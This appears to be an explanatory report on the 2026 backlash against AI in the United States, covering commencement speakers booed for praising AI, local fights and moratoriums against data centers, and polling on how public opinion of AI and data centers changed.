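Gloria Caulfield, an executive at the real estate developer Tavistock, spoke on May 8 at the University of Central Florida (UCF) to graduates in the arts, humanities and communication, many of whom had studied film, animation or other creative subjects. She alienated some of them early by praising wealthy executives such as Jeff Bezos, according to The Star's *Graduates boo commencement speech about AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. Then she called AI "the next industrial revolution." The crowd murmured, then booed, and someone yelled "AI SUCKS!", according to 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’*. Caulfield turned around with her hands out and asked what had happened.

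Caulfield then said that only a few years ago AI "was not a factor in our lives," and the graduates cheered. They booed again when she added that people now had it in the palm of their hands. The cheer is good evidence that they were reacting to AI, because a crowd that just disliked Caulfield would have had no reason to applaud her.

The next day, graduates at Middle Tennessee State University booed Scott Borchetta, the head of Big Machine Records, when he said that AI was "rewriting production as we sit here." SiliconANGLE's *Eric Schmidt booed during commencement speech over AI remarks* (2026) lists this as one of three such incidents within two weeks. Borchetta was blunter than Caulfield, telling the graduates to "deal with it" and urging them to make the tool work for them. According to Moneywise, the university had named a college after him when he gave it $15 million.

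The third speaker was Eric Schmidt, who spoke at the University of Arizona on Friday, May 15. The University of Arizona's *Thousands celebrate the newest graduating class at U of A's 162nd Commencement* (2026) gives that date, and the Arizona Daily Star had announced a 7:30 p.m. start that day. SiliconANGLE and Fortune (2026) wrongly dated the speech to Sunday.

Schmidt began by recalling that he and his colleagues had believed they were building computers for the greater good, and he admitted that people now often used them to divide and enrage each other. The booing built up when he said that AI would touch "every profession, every classroom, every hospital, every laboratory," according to the Associated Press story *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026).

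"I can hear you," Schmidt answered. He said their generation feared "that the machines are coming, that the jobs are evaporating," that the climate was breaking and that they were inheriting a mess they had not made. He called these fears "rational," Fox Business' *Eric Schmidt met with boos during University of Arizona commencement speech* reported, but argued against rejecting AI. According to NPR, the graduates also booed when he said that AI would certainly shape the world and the only question was whether they would help shape AI.

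Two parts of his advice were also hard to reconcile. He told the graduates that the future was unfinished and theirs to shape. But he also said that anyone offered "a seat on the rocket ship" should get on without asking which seat, Aftermath reported. Someone who accepts any role offered is poorly placed to shape that future.

Students at Marquette University in Milwaukee petitioned to replace Chris Duffey, an "AI evangelist" at the software company Adobe, as their speaker, and some booed him when he spoke. At Glendale Community College, near Phoenix, graduates booed an AI system that was reading out their names. It announced names in the wrong order and skipped many, according to Axios' *Grads boo AI at commencement ceremonies* (2026). The Glendale graduates had just watched AI spoil part of their ceremony, so their boos are weaker evidence of how they view AI in general.

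### The graduates' reasons

The UCF graduates were entering fields where AI can already produce some of the work. Ethan Lubin, who booed Caulfield and was looking for work as a video editor, told the New York Times that many graduates feared companies were using AI "to replace artists rather than work alongside them." Madison Fuentes, a creative writing graduate, said young people accepted that AI existed but struggled with it "taking away job opportunities from us," according to News 6's *What made UCF graduates boo a commencement speaker talking AI?* (2026).

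Her distinction explains how a graduate could agree that AI was the next industrial revolution and still boo, since the first one put many skilled craftspeople out of work. This counters the claim, made online by some of Caulfield's defenders, that graduates were punishing her for telling the truth.

Some students also resented mixed messages from their universities. Olivia Malone, who was graduating from Arizona, told the Associated Press that students were "penalized for using" AI and then had to listen to a champion of it. Sami Wargo, who joined in booing Duffey at Marquette, had applied for about 30 jobs without getting one. Many of the job descriptions said applicants must "collaborate with AI." She didn't know what that meant, and most of her classes had banned AI.

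Many of the people who dislike AI also use it, which Fortune said could make students' attitudes seem paradoxical. In a Gallup poll that Hollingsworth and Gecker cited, about half of those aged 14 to 29 said they used AI daily or weekly. But someone can find AI useful for an assignment and still fear what it will do to hiring. Some students also feel they have little choice. Emkay Manfull, a UCF freshman, said teachers and speakers had told students all year that they would fall behind if they didn't use it.

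Malone also made the sharpest complaint about salesmanship, saying Schmidt's speech felt like "the longest Gemini ad ever," a reference to Google's AI model. Schmidt had left Google's leadership years before, but he still had a lot of money in the industry. He is worth about $52 billion, mostly from his stake in Google's parent company, according to the Miami Herald's *Ex-girlfriend of former Google CEO Eric Schmidt ordered to pay him*. His family office had also reportedly invested in more than a dozen AI startups. These investments don't make his predictions wrong, but Malone had reason to suspect that he would benefit if graduates took his advice.

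At UCF, the complaint was more that the speech had little to do with its audience. Dillon Delaney, a digital media graduate, called it "word salad, empty platitudes" in an interview for the Miami Herald's *UCF graduates boo ‘tone deaf’ speaker who praised AI*. He did not boo, but he understood why others did.

Some artists would have objected to AI even if their jobs were secure. Max Pascual, who graduated in fine arts that day, wrote that people who promote generative AI don't understand that artists "find the labour fulfilling." Promising artists who feel this way that AI will do the work faster gives them more reason to object.

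There is less evidence that concern about the environment caused the booing. Manfull had sworn off AI partly for environmental reasons, and students in Denver and Washington raised the subject with NPR, but none of them was graduating at the ceremonies where speakers were booed. Graduates at those ceremonies talked about jobs, art and the speakers. None of the students quoted mentioned human extinction, a recurring fear in the writings attributed to the man accused of attacking Altman's home.

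### The job market for new graduates

The graduates were right that the job market was bad. Hollingsworth and Gecker reported that unemployment among college graduates aged 22 to 27 was the highest in a dozen years, presumably leaving out the pandemic spike. In a survey of 1,000 recent graduates by Cengage, an education technology company, 30% in 2025 said they had found full-time jobs, down from 41% in 2024. If Cengage questioned both classes at the same time, the 2024 graduates would have had an extra year to look, which would exaggerate the drop.

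Neither figure shows how much of the problem AI caused. Any slowdown in hiring tends to hurt new graduates most, because they need a first job while older workers can stay in the ones they have. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to compare entry-level hiring in occupations where AI can do much of the work with hiring in occupations where it can't, and rule out other differences between them. Many graduates in the Cengage survey said they worried about AI replacing jobs, but this doesn't show why employers turned them down. Wargo can't know whether AI affected the outcome of her 30 applications.

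There are still reasons to think AI had some effect. Fox Business noted that companies including IBM and Klarna, a payments firm, had publicly discussed using AI to reduce some staffing, particularly in administrative and entry-level roles. Axios described a job market "on ice" while employers waited to see how AI would change the staff they needed. If that is right, graduates could miss out on jobs that AI can't yet do, simply because employers expect it to do them soon. The harm would be hard to measure, because nobody is laid off and no software visibly takes over the work.

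It was reasonable for the graduates to believe that AI was hurting their job prospects, but these figures don't show how much of the trouble it caused. In a 2025 Harvard poll, about 70% of college students called AI a threat to their job prospects.

### The campaign against Schmidt

Arizona is the hardest of the three cases to interpret, because student groups had asked people to boo Schmidt for reasons unrelated to AI. Michelle Ritter, his former girlfriend and business partner, had sued him in 2025, alleging sexual assault and harassment. Schmidt denied the allegations, and his lawyer called them "false and defamatory." Students started a petition on April 28 to cancel the speech, and it had more than 1,260 signatures two days before the ceremony. They also planned to hand out flyers and urged people to turn their backs or boo when Schmidt came on.

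After the ceremony, an arbitrator found in a preliminary ruling that Ritter's statement that Schmidt had raped her was false. The arbitrator ordered her to pay him $10.7 million, the Miami Herald reported on June 2. A federal lawsuit that Ritter had filed in April to challenge the arbitration was still pending.

Malone said people near her were also shouting about the "Epstein files," the records of investigations into the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Schmidt's name appears in them, which does not imply wrongdoing. The Arizona Daily Star noted that national reports had found little or no direct interaction between Schmidt and Epstein.

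Some of the booing was therefore about Schmidt himself. But the campaigners had asked for boos when he appeared, and Fox Business described the mood shifting when he turned to AI. Most likely, the campaign made people readier to boo, and his remarks on AI brought in many who had never heard of the lawsuit. The campaign was also connected to AI, since Audrey Zelinka, one of its speakers, told the Star that students already disagreed with Google's AI policies and its work for the military, and learned of the allegations when they "looked deeper."

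The speeches in Florida and Tennessee are better evidence that graduates were booing AI, because there was no known organized campaign against either speaker. Caulfield was also far less famous than Schmidt, so most graduates probably had no opinion of her beforehand.

### Speakers who avoided the boos

Audiences responded well to some speeches about AI that spring. Graduates of Grand Valley State University in Michigan applauded and cheered on May 1 when Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told them they all had AI, "actual intelligence," according to Nautilus' *Finally a Commencement Speech That Gets AI Right* (2026). Ben Sherwood, chief executive of The Daily Beast, told graduate students at Loyola Marymount University (LMU) that machines could generate answers but "cannot live a human life." LMU contrasted his speech with those that audiences had criticized for embracing AI.

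Both men praised the graduates at AI's expense, but praising people was not enough to win over a crowd. Duffey told the Marquette graduates that "only you can decide what should be done" with innovation, and Schmidt urged his audience to protect what made them human. Students may have reacted differently to Duffey and Schmidt because they saw them as people with AI to sell. The graduates were not hostile to everyone from the technology industry, since Wozniak made his name there too.

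Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that run much of the world's AI, may have been an exception. He gave the commencement address at Carnegie Mellon University on May 10, and there are no known reports of booing. Carnegie Mellon's own account might omit any booing, as the University of Arizona's long account of Schmidt's speech did. But journalists were collecting such incidents later that month and would probably have included Huang if he had been booed. Carnegie Mellon is known for computer science and robotics, and many of its graduates could expect AI to create jobs for them.

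No one can say how common the booing was. The United States has several thousand colleges, and speeches about AI that audiences sat through politely did not make the news. No one counted the people booing at each ceremony, either. Videos can make a few hundred loud graduates seem like a whole stadium, and they don't reveal critics who kept quiet, like Delaney.

The publicity may also have encouraged other graduates to boo. One post on X with a clip of Caulfield's speech drew more than 6 million views, and Delaney's friends in Alabama texted him after seeing it on CNN. By the time Schmidt spoke a week later, many Arizona graduates probably knew that another class had booed a speaker over AI. A month after that, around 200 Stanford graduates walked out on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to an SFGate count that Fortune (2026) cited. AI was only one of their grievances.

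## Why did towns and rural counties fight data centers?

People who lived near a planned data center often had a real chance of stopping it, because most developers need permission from a town or county before they can build. Many residents expected higher electricity bills, noise and the loss of open land, with few permanent jobs in return. Some were just as angry about the process, because they believed officials had settled the matter with the developer before telling the public.

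### How a local fight runs

The rules differ from state to state, but a fight typically goes like this:

1. A developer finds a large site near strong power lines and buys it, or buys an option on it. Developers often do this through a company with an unfamiliar name, so that landowners don't raise their prices.
2. The developer negotiates with local officials about taxes, roads and water. It often asks them to sign confidentiality agreements, so residents may hear only rumors.
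3. The developer applies for whatever permission the site needs. This is usually a rezoning or a special permit, and sometimes the town also has to annex the land.
4. The planning commission and then the council hold public hearings and vote.
5. If the council approves the project, opponents can sue, collect signatures for a referendum or try to vote the council out. If it refuses, the developer can sue.

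Residents have the most power when a project needs rezoning, because councils are generally free to refuse. Some developers give up before the vote. Natelli Investments, for example, withdrew its applications for a 190-acre data center in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests and petitions (Rogelberg, 2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*).

Residents have much less power if the zoning already allows a data center. The developer can then build "by right," and officials have to approve any plan that meets the written rules. *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a guide to moratoriums from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a dispute involving a developer that relied on a county permit confirming this right. The developer argues that a later moratorium can't take the right away.

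Local refusals don't always stop data centers. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported. Developers have also begun suing over refusals and won some early victories, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*.

### Festus, Missouri

The developer CRG Clayco wanted to build a $6 billion data center on about 360 wooded acres in Festus, a small city south of St. Louis. It was probably meant for one of the biggest technology companies, but nobody had publicly named the future operator.

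The city administrator, Greg Camp, thought the project was a once-in-a-lifetime chance to raise revenue for the city, the county and other local bodies that collect taxes. The council had unanimously approved several early steps. In early March, Mayor Sam Richards said he believed the opponents were a vocal minority, according to Audacy's *Festus Voters Oust Councilmen Amidst Data Center Fight*.

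On March 30, residents filled the town's gym for a council meeting and tried to stop the next step, the council's approval of rules for the development. KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026) describes a raucous meeting where people complained that officials were ignoring them and criticized how the city was dealing with the developer. Opponents had used a public records request to obtain messages in which city officials called them "uneducated." The council approved the rules anyway, with two members voting no.

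Eight days later, all four council members up for reelection lost to candidates who opposed the data center, and none of the four got more than 35% of the vote. Many people skip local elections, so this doesn't prove that most residents opposed the project. But a small minority could hardly have produced these results, so the mayor was probably wrong about his opponents.

One of the losers, Brian Wehner, had voted against the rules on March 30. He had supported the earlier steps, which voters may have held against him. They may also have wanted to replace the whole council because of how it had treated them. Dan Moore, who won one of the seats, said residents had been "ignored for way too long," and Rick Belleville, another winner, said transparency was a major reason he ran. Neither man mentioned AI in his quoted remarks.

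A union-backed political committee spent about $40,000 supporting the incumbents, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. It also reported that opponents had sued to cancel the rezoning and the development agreement, alleging secret talks, too little public notice, violations of the open records law and "spot zoning" (giving one piece of land special treatment that doesn't fit its surroundings).

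Tomich (2026), in *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal*, reported from the town that the four new members took their seats on April 13. The other four seats had not been on the ballot, but one of those members, Staci Templeton, had also voted no on March 30, so critics of the project probably had five of the eight votes. However, the old council had already approved the agreement, and the developer could sue if the new council tried to back out. Residents were also collecting signatures to recall the mayor.

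Elsewhere in Missouri that day, voters in Independence, near Kansas City, removed council members who had approved tax breaks for a data center, KCUR (2026) reported. Voters also removed the mayor of Pacific, where residents were fighting another project. CRG Clayco had already met opposition in St. Charles, which responded to its proposal with a yearlong moratorium.

### Moratoriums in counties and states

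A moratorium gives officials time to write rules on matters such as noise and distance from homes. *The Rack Report* (2026), from the law firm Perkins Coie, calls these measures regulatory "time-outs" and distinguishes them from bans. Many governments let their moratoriums lapse once permanent rules are in place, and developers that meet the rules can then build.

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. One was Imperial County, a farming county in southeastern California, where a company wants to build what would be the state's largest data center. The county adopted an emergency moratorium, and the developer went to court. California law allows such a measure only if there is a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and the developer argues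 that residents' opposition isn't one. WilmerHale reported that at a hearing on July 28, the court pressed the county to name the "irreparable harm" that justified the moratorium.

The county may find it hard to show that a data center is an immediate threat before it is built, since it doesn't yet make noise or use water. But if officials wait until the threat is immediate, the developer may already have a right to build. This is a good reason to write the rules early. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) described state and local governments from Alaska to Florida restricting data centers before anyone had proposed a specific project.

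Some rural counties have fewer legal tools for restricting data centers. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to impose a moratorium, and Texas counties have no general power to zone land. In November, voters in Adams County, Ohio, approved zoning for unincorporated areas that had none, so a developer there would now need suitably zoned land.

Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Maine came close to enacting the first one. Its legislature passed a bill to pause until 2027 any new data center that needed at least 20 megawatts of power, and to set up a council to study data centers' effects on the grid and electricity prices. The bill would have exempted small sites, but not one the size of the Wake County project, which would have used 250 megawatts. It never became law, and an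 attempt in Oklahoma also failed. By September, New York Governor Kathy Hochul had put into effect a one-year pause on permits for large data centers.

Critics say moratoriums create uncertainty and send investment to places with more predictable rules, S&P Global reported. Losing that investment would hurt a town that wants the tax revenue, but it may suit one that doesn't want a data center.

### The objections and the figures

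Electricity prices may be the objection with the broadest appeal. Jamil Davis, a voter organizer in northern Florida, said people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on doors that fall (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Studies cited by Rogelberg estimate that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Wholesale power is only part of a household bill, which also covers power lines and other costs. If it made up half of a $150 monthly bill, the bill would rise by roughly $5, which would annoy people, to $22, which would hurt poor households.

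New power lines and substations could also raise residents' electric bills, depending on who pays for them. Utilities plan to spend $1.4 trillion on the grid by 2030, largely because of data centers, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*. Some of the country's grid is old and would need replacing anyway. A large new customer can lower other people's bills if it pays for the equipment it needs and shares the cost of existing lines. Maryland passed a law in May that requires data centers to pay for their own energy upgrades. Residents of states without such a rule have more reason to worry.

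But a local ban does little to hold down wholesale power prices, because many towns and counties buy from the same regional grid. If the developer builds 50 miles away instead, residents may pay about the same increase and get none of the tax revenue.

Water is mainly a local issue. *AI Companies, Data Centers Must Defend Themselves* (Murdock, 2026) cites figures from Unleash Prosperity, a pro-market group, that put direct water use nationwide at 17.4 billion gallons a year for data centers and 531 billion for golf courses. But a single site can need a lot of water. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for projects that use more than 500,000 gallons a day, about as much as 1,700 households using 300 gallons each. Cooling systems that recirculate their water can use far less, so residents need to know a site's design to judge how much it will use.

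Noise affects only the neighbors, but it can affect them every day because cooling fans run around the clock. Backup generators add to it during tests. In North Tonawanda, New York, the council extended a moratorium that blocked a cryptocurrency site from converting to AI, even though the plan included recirculated cooling water. Iceotope's *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)* reports that authorities had cited an operator already on the site for exceeding noise limits. Iceotope sells cooling equipment, so it has an interest in blaming noisy fans, but a citation is better evidence of a noise problem than fears about a data center that hasn't been built.

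Data centers take up too little farmland to threaten the country's food supply. If each of the roughly 1,500 data centers in development covered 360 acres, like the one in Festus, they would occupy 540,000 acres, less than 0.1% of the nearly 900 million acres of American farmland. But the people who complain are usually concerned about a particular place. Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, told Rogelberg that Republicans often worried about property values and an area's changing identity. He also said rural residents had little experience of large data centers, which made hearings more heated. Six buildings 70 feet tall, as in the Wake County plan, would dominate the view in most farm country.

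The complaint that data centers bring few jobs is mostly right. An opponent quoted by Fortune (2025) said a $3 billion building might employ about 30 people. Even 300 would be few for an investment that size. But the town gives up land, some peace and quiet and perhaps tax revenue, not the $3 billion, so whether 30 jobs are worth it depends largely on the size of the tax breaks.

### What supporters expected to gain

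Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, has the world's largest cluster of data centers and is the best example for supporters. The buildings occupy 3% of the county's land and provide almost half of its property tax revenue, according to reporting in The Atlantic that Murdock cited. Buddy Rizer, a county development official, said the money had helped Loudoun build 32 schools and 16 fire stations while lowering its tax rate.

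A rural county with one data center shouldn't expect this much tax revenue. Loudoun has many data centers, and a county that waives most of the taxes to attract its first project may get little for years. Still, one very expensive building can matter more to a small county than to a rich suburb, because the small county has fewer other things to tax. A data center also brings in few new families, so the county doesn't need to build many classrooms.

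Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate, reported that one school district supported a Google data center that would have helped fund it, but opponents defeated the project. The tax revenue would have benefited families across the district, while the people living closest to the site would have put up with most of the noise.

Construction work is the other large benefit. Each job is temporary, but KCUR reported that developers had proposed nearly a dozen data centers in the St. Louis region, and an electrician who moved from one to the next could have steady work for years. That may be why unions spent money on the Festus election. Only Festus residents could vote in it, though, and those who don't work in construction had less reason to care about these jobs.

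### How many projects did opponents stop?

The most widely quoted counts come from Data Center Watch, which the AI security company 10a Labs funds (Exponent, 2025). Data Center Watch collects reports of projects that met local opposition and adds up their value where developers have made it public. It sells its full reports to people interested in the political risks of data centers, so it benefits somewhat when those risks look large. Opponents of data centers also like to quote large totals.

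Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data center projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Data Center Watch. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives that value in one place and $152 billion in another. In the first quarter of 2026, the total was 75 projects worth $130 billion. That was over 50% more projects than in all of 2025, though Brookings wrote that the numbers were about the same. Their total value was 17% lower than the $156 billion figure, so the average project was worth less.

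A blocked project doesn't go ahead at that site, while a delayed one may open a few months late. An earlier Data Center Watch report counted $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones, so more than 70% of the $64 billion total was in projects that could still go ahead.

Cancellation counts are a better measure of how many projects developers abandoned. Heatmap counted two projects canceled because of local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). More than 20 others were canceled in the first quarter of 2026, a record for one quarter. Fortune printed these cancellations alongside the $156 billion total, so readers could mistake that total for the value of abandoned projects.

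| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Projects | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Fortune |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| Heatmap | Canceled | 2025 | 25 | Not given | Uptime Institute |
| Probably Heatmap | Canceled | January–March 2026 | More than 20 | Not given | Fortune |

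Opposition may have peaked in the first quarter of 2026, though it remained much stronger than in 2025. Data Center Watch found 45 projects worth $68 billion blocked or delayed in the second quarter, about half the first quarter's value (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026). In the third quarter, opposition stopped 16 projects, up from seven a year earlier, according to a separate count by Relae, a climate company (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) put the value of the projects halted that quarter at $64 billion. These figures can't confirm a peak, because the trackers may not count the same things.

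It is also hard to know how many of these projects would have gone ahead without opposition, since developers also drop plans when they find a better site or can't get enough power. In Wake County, Natelli blamed zoning changes, though residents had also been protesting. A developer that gives up in one town may also propose a similar project in another.

Opponents stopped some data centers in 2025, but the construction boom continued. The year's 25 cancellations equaled about 3% of the roughly 770 planned projects, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reported that construction starts were still rising quickly in the fall.

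### How many places had banned them?

By mid-July, a database run by the technology hedge fund Interconnected Capital listed 127 bans in 40 states, 11 of them permanent, according to Murdock. The fund built the database for its own use because it saw local opposition as a risk to investments in AI, and later made a version public. Interconnected Capital's *Tracking the Bipartisan Punching Bag* explains that the data cover announcements of moratoriums since January 2023.

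Most of these bans are therefore temporary, and some may never have taken effect. In the spring, Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* cited 69 jurisdictions in its headline, but the tracker showed only 50 active bans and four permanent ones. Others were proposals or had expired. It isn't clear whether the July count of 127 also included proposals and expired bans.

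The tracker probably also missed many places. In September, *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) counted 632 jurisdictions that had recently paused data centers. That count comes from GatherGov, a company that searches the meeting records of more than 9,000 local governments and sells the results. Some of the increase since July must be real, but searching meeting records also finds small towns that never made the news. According to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito), an independent researcher had collected the text of 348 moratoriums. The true number was probably in the hundreds by the fall.

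### The November votes

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election tracker Ballotpedia, reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers on November 3 and chose the restrictive side in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected all 13 in favor of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

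Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Voters in the city of Wilmington rejected four measures to rezone residential land for data centers. In Maine, where the statewide moratorium had failed, voters approved three local six-month moratoriums and one partial ban.

Only five of the 27 successful measures were full bans. Twelve were partial bans, some of which applied only to large data centers. Nine of the 41 measures were nonbinding, including seven on whether to express support for data centers.

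The places that voted were also not a representative sample of the country. Citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot, Mahoney reported, and people rarely organize a petition where most of their neighbors welcome the project. But 77% of voters in these contests rejected data centers, a very large majority even for places with active opposition. Voters had also taken the restrictive side in all six local measures earlier in the year, including a permanent ban that Monterey Park, California, approved in June by 86% to 14%.

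Three more votes were due in December. Two in Clarksville, Arkansas, were on bonds for data centers, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, was on whether to prohibit them.

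## How fast did public opinion of AI sour?

Americans' concern about AI in general rose mostly in 2023, about three years before the attacks and the booing. Their opinion of data centers changed much faster, between early 2025 and the summer of 2026.

News reports in May 2026 described one sudden change in public opinion of AI. The Wall Street Journal wrote that "pollsters and historians" found the souring "all but unprecedented in its speed," in a report that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in full. Entrepreneur's summary of the report went further, saying that pollsters considered the shift "from curious to downright hostile" unprecedented in its speed. The Journal hadn't mentioned curiosity. It supported its claim with one quotation, from Gregory Ferenstein, who had recently run a poll with researchers at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. Ferenstein said he didn't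 think he had ever seen something "intensify this quickly." But the figures the Journal printed from his poll describe a single moment, and measuring how fast opinion changed takes at least two polls with the same question.

### Concern about AI since 2021

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It conducted the latest survey, of 3,488 adults, from June 22 to 28 and published the results in August.

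| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 15 points, 14 of them in the eight months between December 2022 and August 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and millions of people were hearing about chatbots or trying one for the first time. The center worded its question a little differently in 2021, but it used the same wording in December 2022 and August 2023. The figure has hardly moved since. In June 2026, after the firebombing, the shooting and the commencement speeches, it was the same as in August 2023.

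Even in 2021, only 18% of adults were more excited than concerned, and the most common answer was an equal mix of the two. "Curious to hostile" doesn't describe these answers well, partly because being concerned isn't the same as being hostile. But the question doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly uneasy in 2023 and furious in 2026 would have given the same answer both times, so Ferenstein could be right that feelings intensified.

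The steady total also combines opposite changes by age. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%.

*How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026), a newsletter's compilation of polls, reports a similar change in a Gallup survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29. In one year, excitement about AI fell 14 points to 22%, and anger rose 9 points to 31%. Of these polls, this one comes closest to showing a shift from curiosity to hostility, and it fits the boos at graduation, though fewer than a third of respondents said they were angry.

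### Harm, jobs and favorability

Answers to other questions changed more than answers to the one about concern and excitement. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults several of the same questions in polls released in April 2025 and March 2026. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% for their day-to-day lives and from 54% to 64% for education. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%.

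Different answer options may explain why Quinnipiac found an 11-point rise in expected harm while another pollster found almost no change in concern over roughly the same year. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer. The share who didn't know fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%, so the net change came more from undecided people forming a view than from optimists changing their minds. In the other survey, undecided people could say they were equally excited and concerned, and more than a third of respondents still did.

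McClain and Park reported that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The share rose more among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. But when CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults with YouGov in mid-May, a majority expected AI to take jobs, "as was true over the past year."

There is less evidence about whether people view AI positively or negatively overall. In YouGov polling cited by Axios, negative views rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. If they followed the same course as concern, much of the rise came in 2023, but two readings can't show when it happened. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between February 27 and March 3, 2026, found 26% positive and 46% negative (Angelo 2026, *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*). That is low, but without an earlier reading it can't show how fast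 opinion changed.

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 adult citizens in February and March, then another 1,320 from June 16 to July 19. The share who expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change within the 3.5-point margin of error. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between the two surveys, according to the center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The surveys are strong evidence that the spring's events did not turn many more Americans against AI itself.

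### Opposition to data centers

The claim of extraordinary speed holds up much better for data centers. The table lists polls that repeated a question.

| Pollster and sample | Answer | Earlier reading | Later reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, registered voters | Oppose data centers in their local area | 26% (March 2025) | 65% (April 2026) | Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) |
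| Heatmap, registered voters | Would oppose one near where they live | 42% (August 2025) | 75% (August 2026) | NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) |
| Annenberg, adult citizens | Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Marquette, Wisconsin voters | Costs of large data centers outweigh benefits | 55% (October 2025) | 70% (February 2026) | Alberto |
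| Washington Post–Schar School, Virginia voters | Comfortable with one in their community | 69% (2023) | 35% (April 2026) | Alberto |

Heatmap's figures, as reported by NationofChange, suggest that opposition grew fastest during the spring, from 51% in February to about 70% in May. Any damage the April shooting in Indianapolis did to the opponents' cause was too small to reverse this trend.

Change Research found that opposition had already doubled to 52% by December 2025. Its series and Heatmap's are not fully independent, because Embold Research, which ran polls for Heatmap, is Change Research's research arm, and both series surveyed registered voters online. But Annenberg used a different firm and also found a sharp rise, so the trend is almost certainly real, though its exact size is uncertain.

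Many people were probably forming an opinion for the first time rather than changing one. In early 2025 most voters told Change Research they had heard little or nothing about data centers being built in their communities. Although 51% supported having them locally, people who had barely heard of data centers could easily change their minds. Hearings, news stories and higher electricity bills followed.

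Few opponents of data centers were familiar with one. In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), only 8% of Americans were sure they lived near a data center, and another 15% thought they might. About 38% live within five miles of one. Many of them evidently haven't noticed, which should reassure people who fear data centers, although five miles is too far to hear a cooling fan and some of the older data centers are much smaller than the ones now planned.

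Comparing different polls can create a false trend. From March 2 to 18, 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI technology, and 71% were opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). That was 22 points more than Annenberg found at about the same time. Gallup offered four choices, from strongly favor to strongly oppose, while Annenberg also let people say they neither supported nor opposed it, and a quarter of them did so in the summer. A Politico poll early in the year found 28% opposed and 37% in favor, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, so comparing it with Gallup's would wrongly suggest that support had collapsed.

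In the Politico poll, much of the support for data centers depended on their not raising residents' energy bills. Support fell from 37% to 23% if the data center would add $5 a month to people's bills, and to 12% if it would add $50. By 2030, a household with a $150 monthly bill might face an increase of about $5 at the low end of the estimates for wholesale electricity costs.

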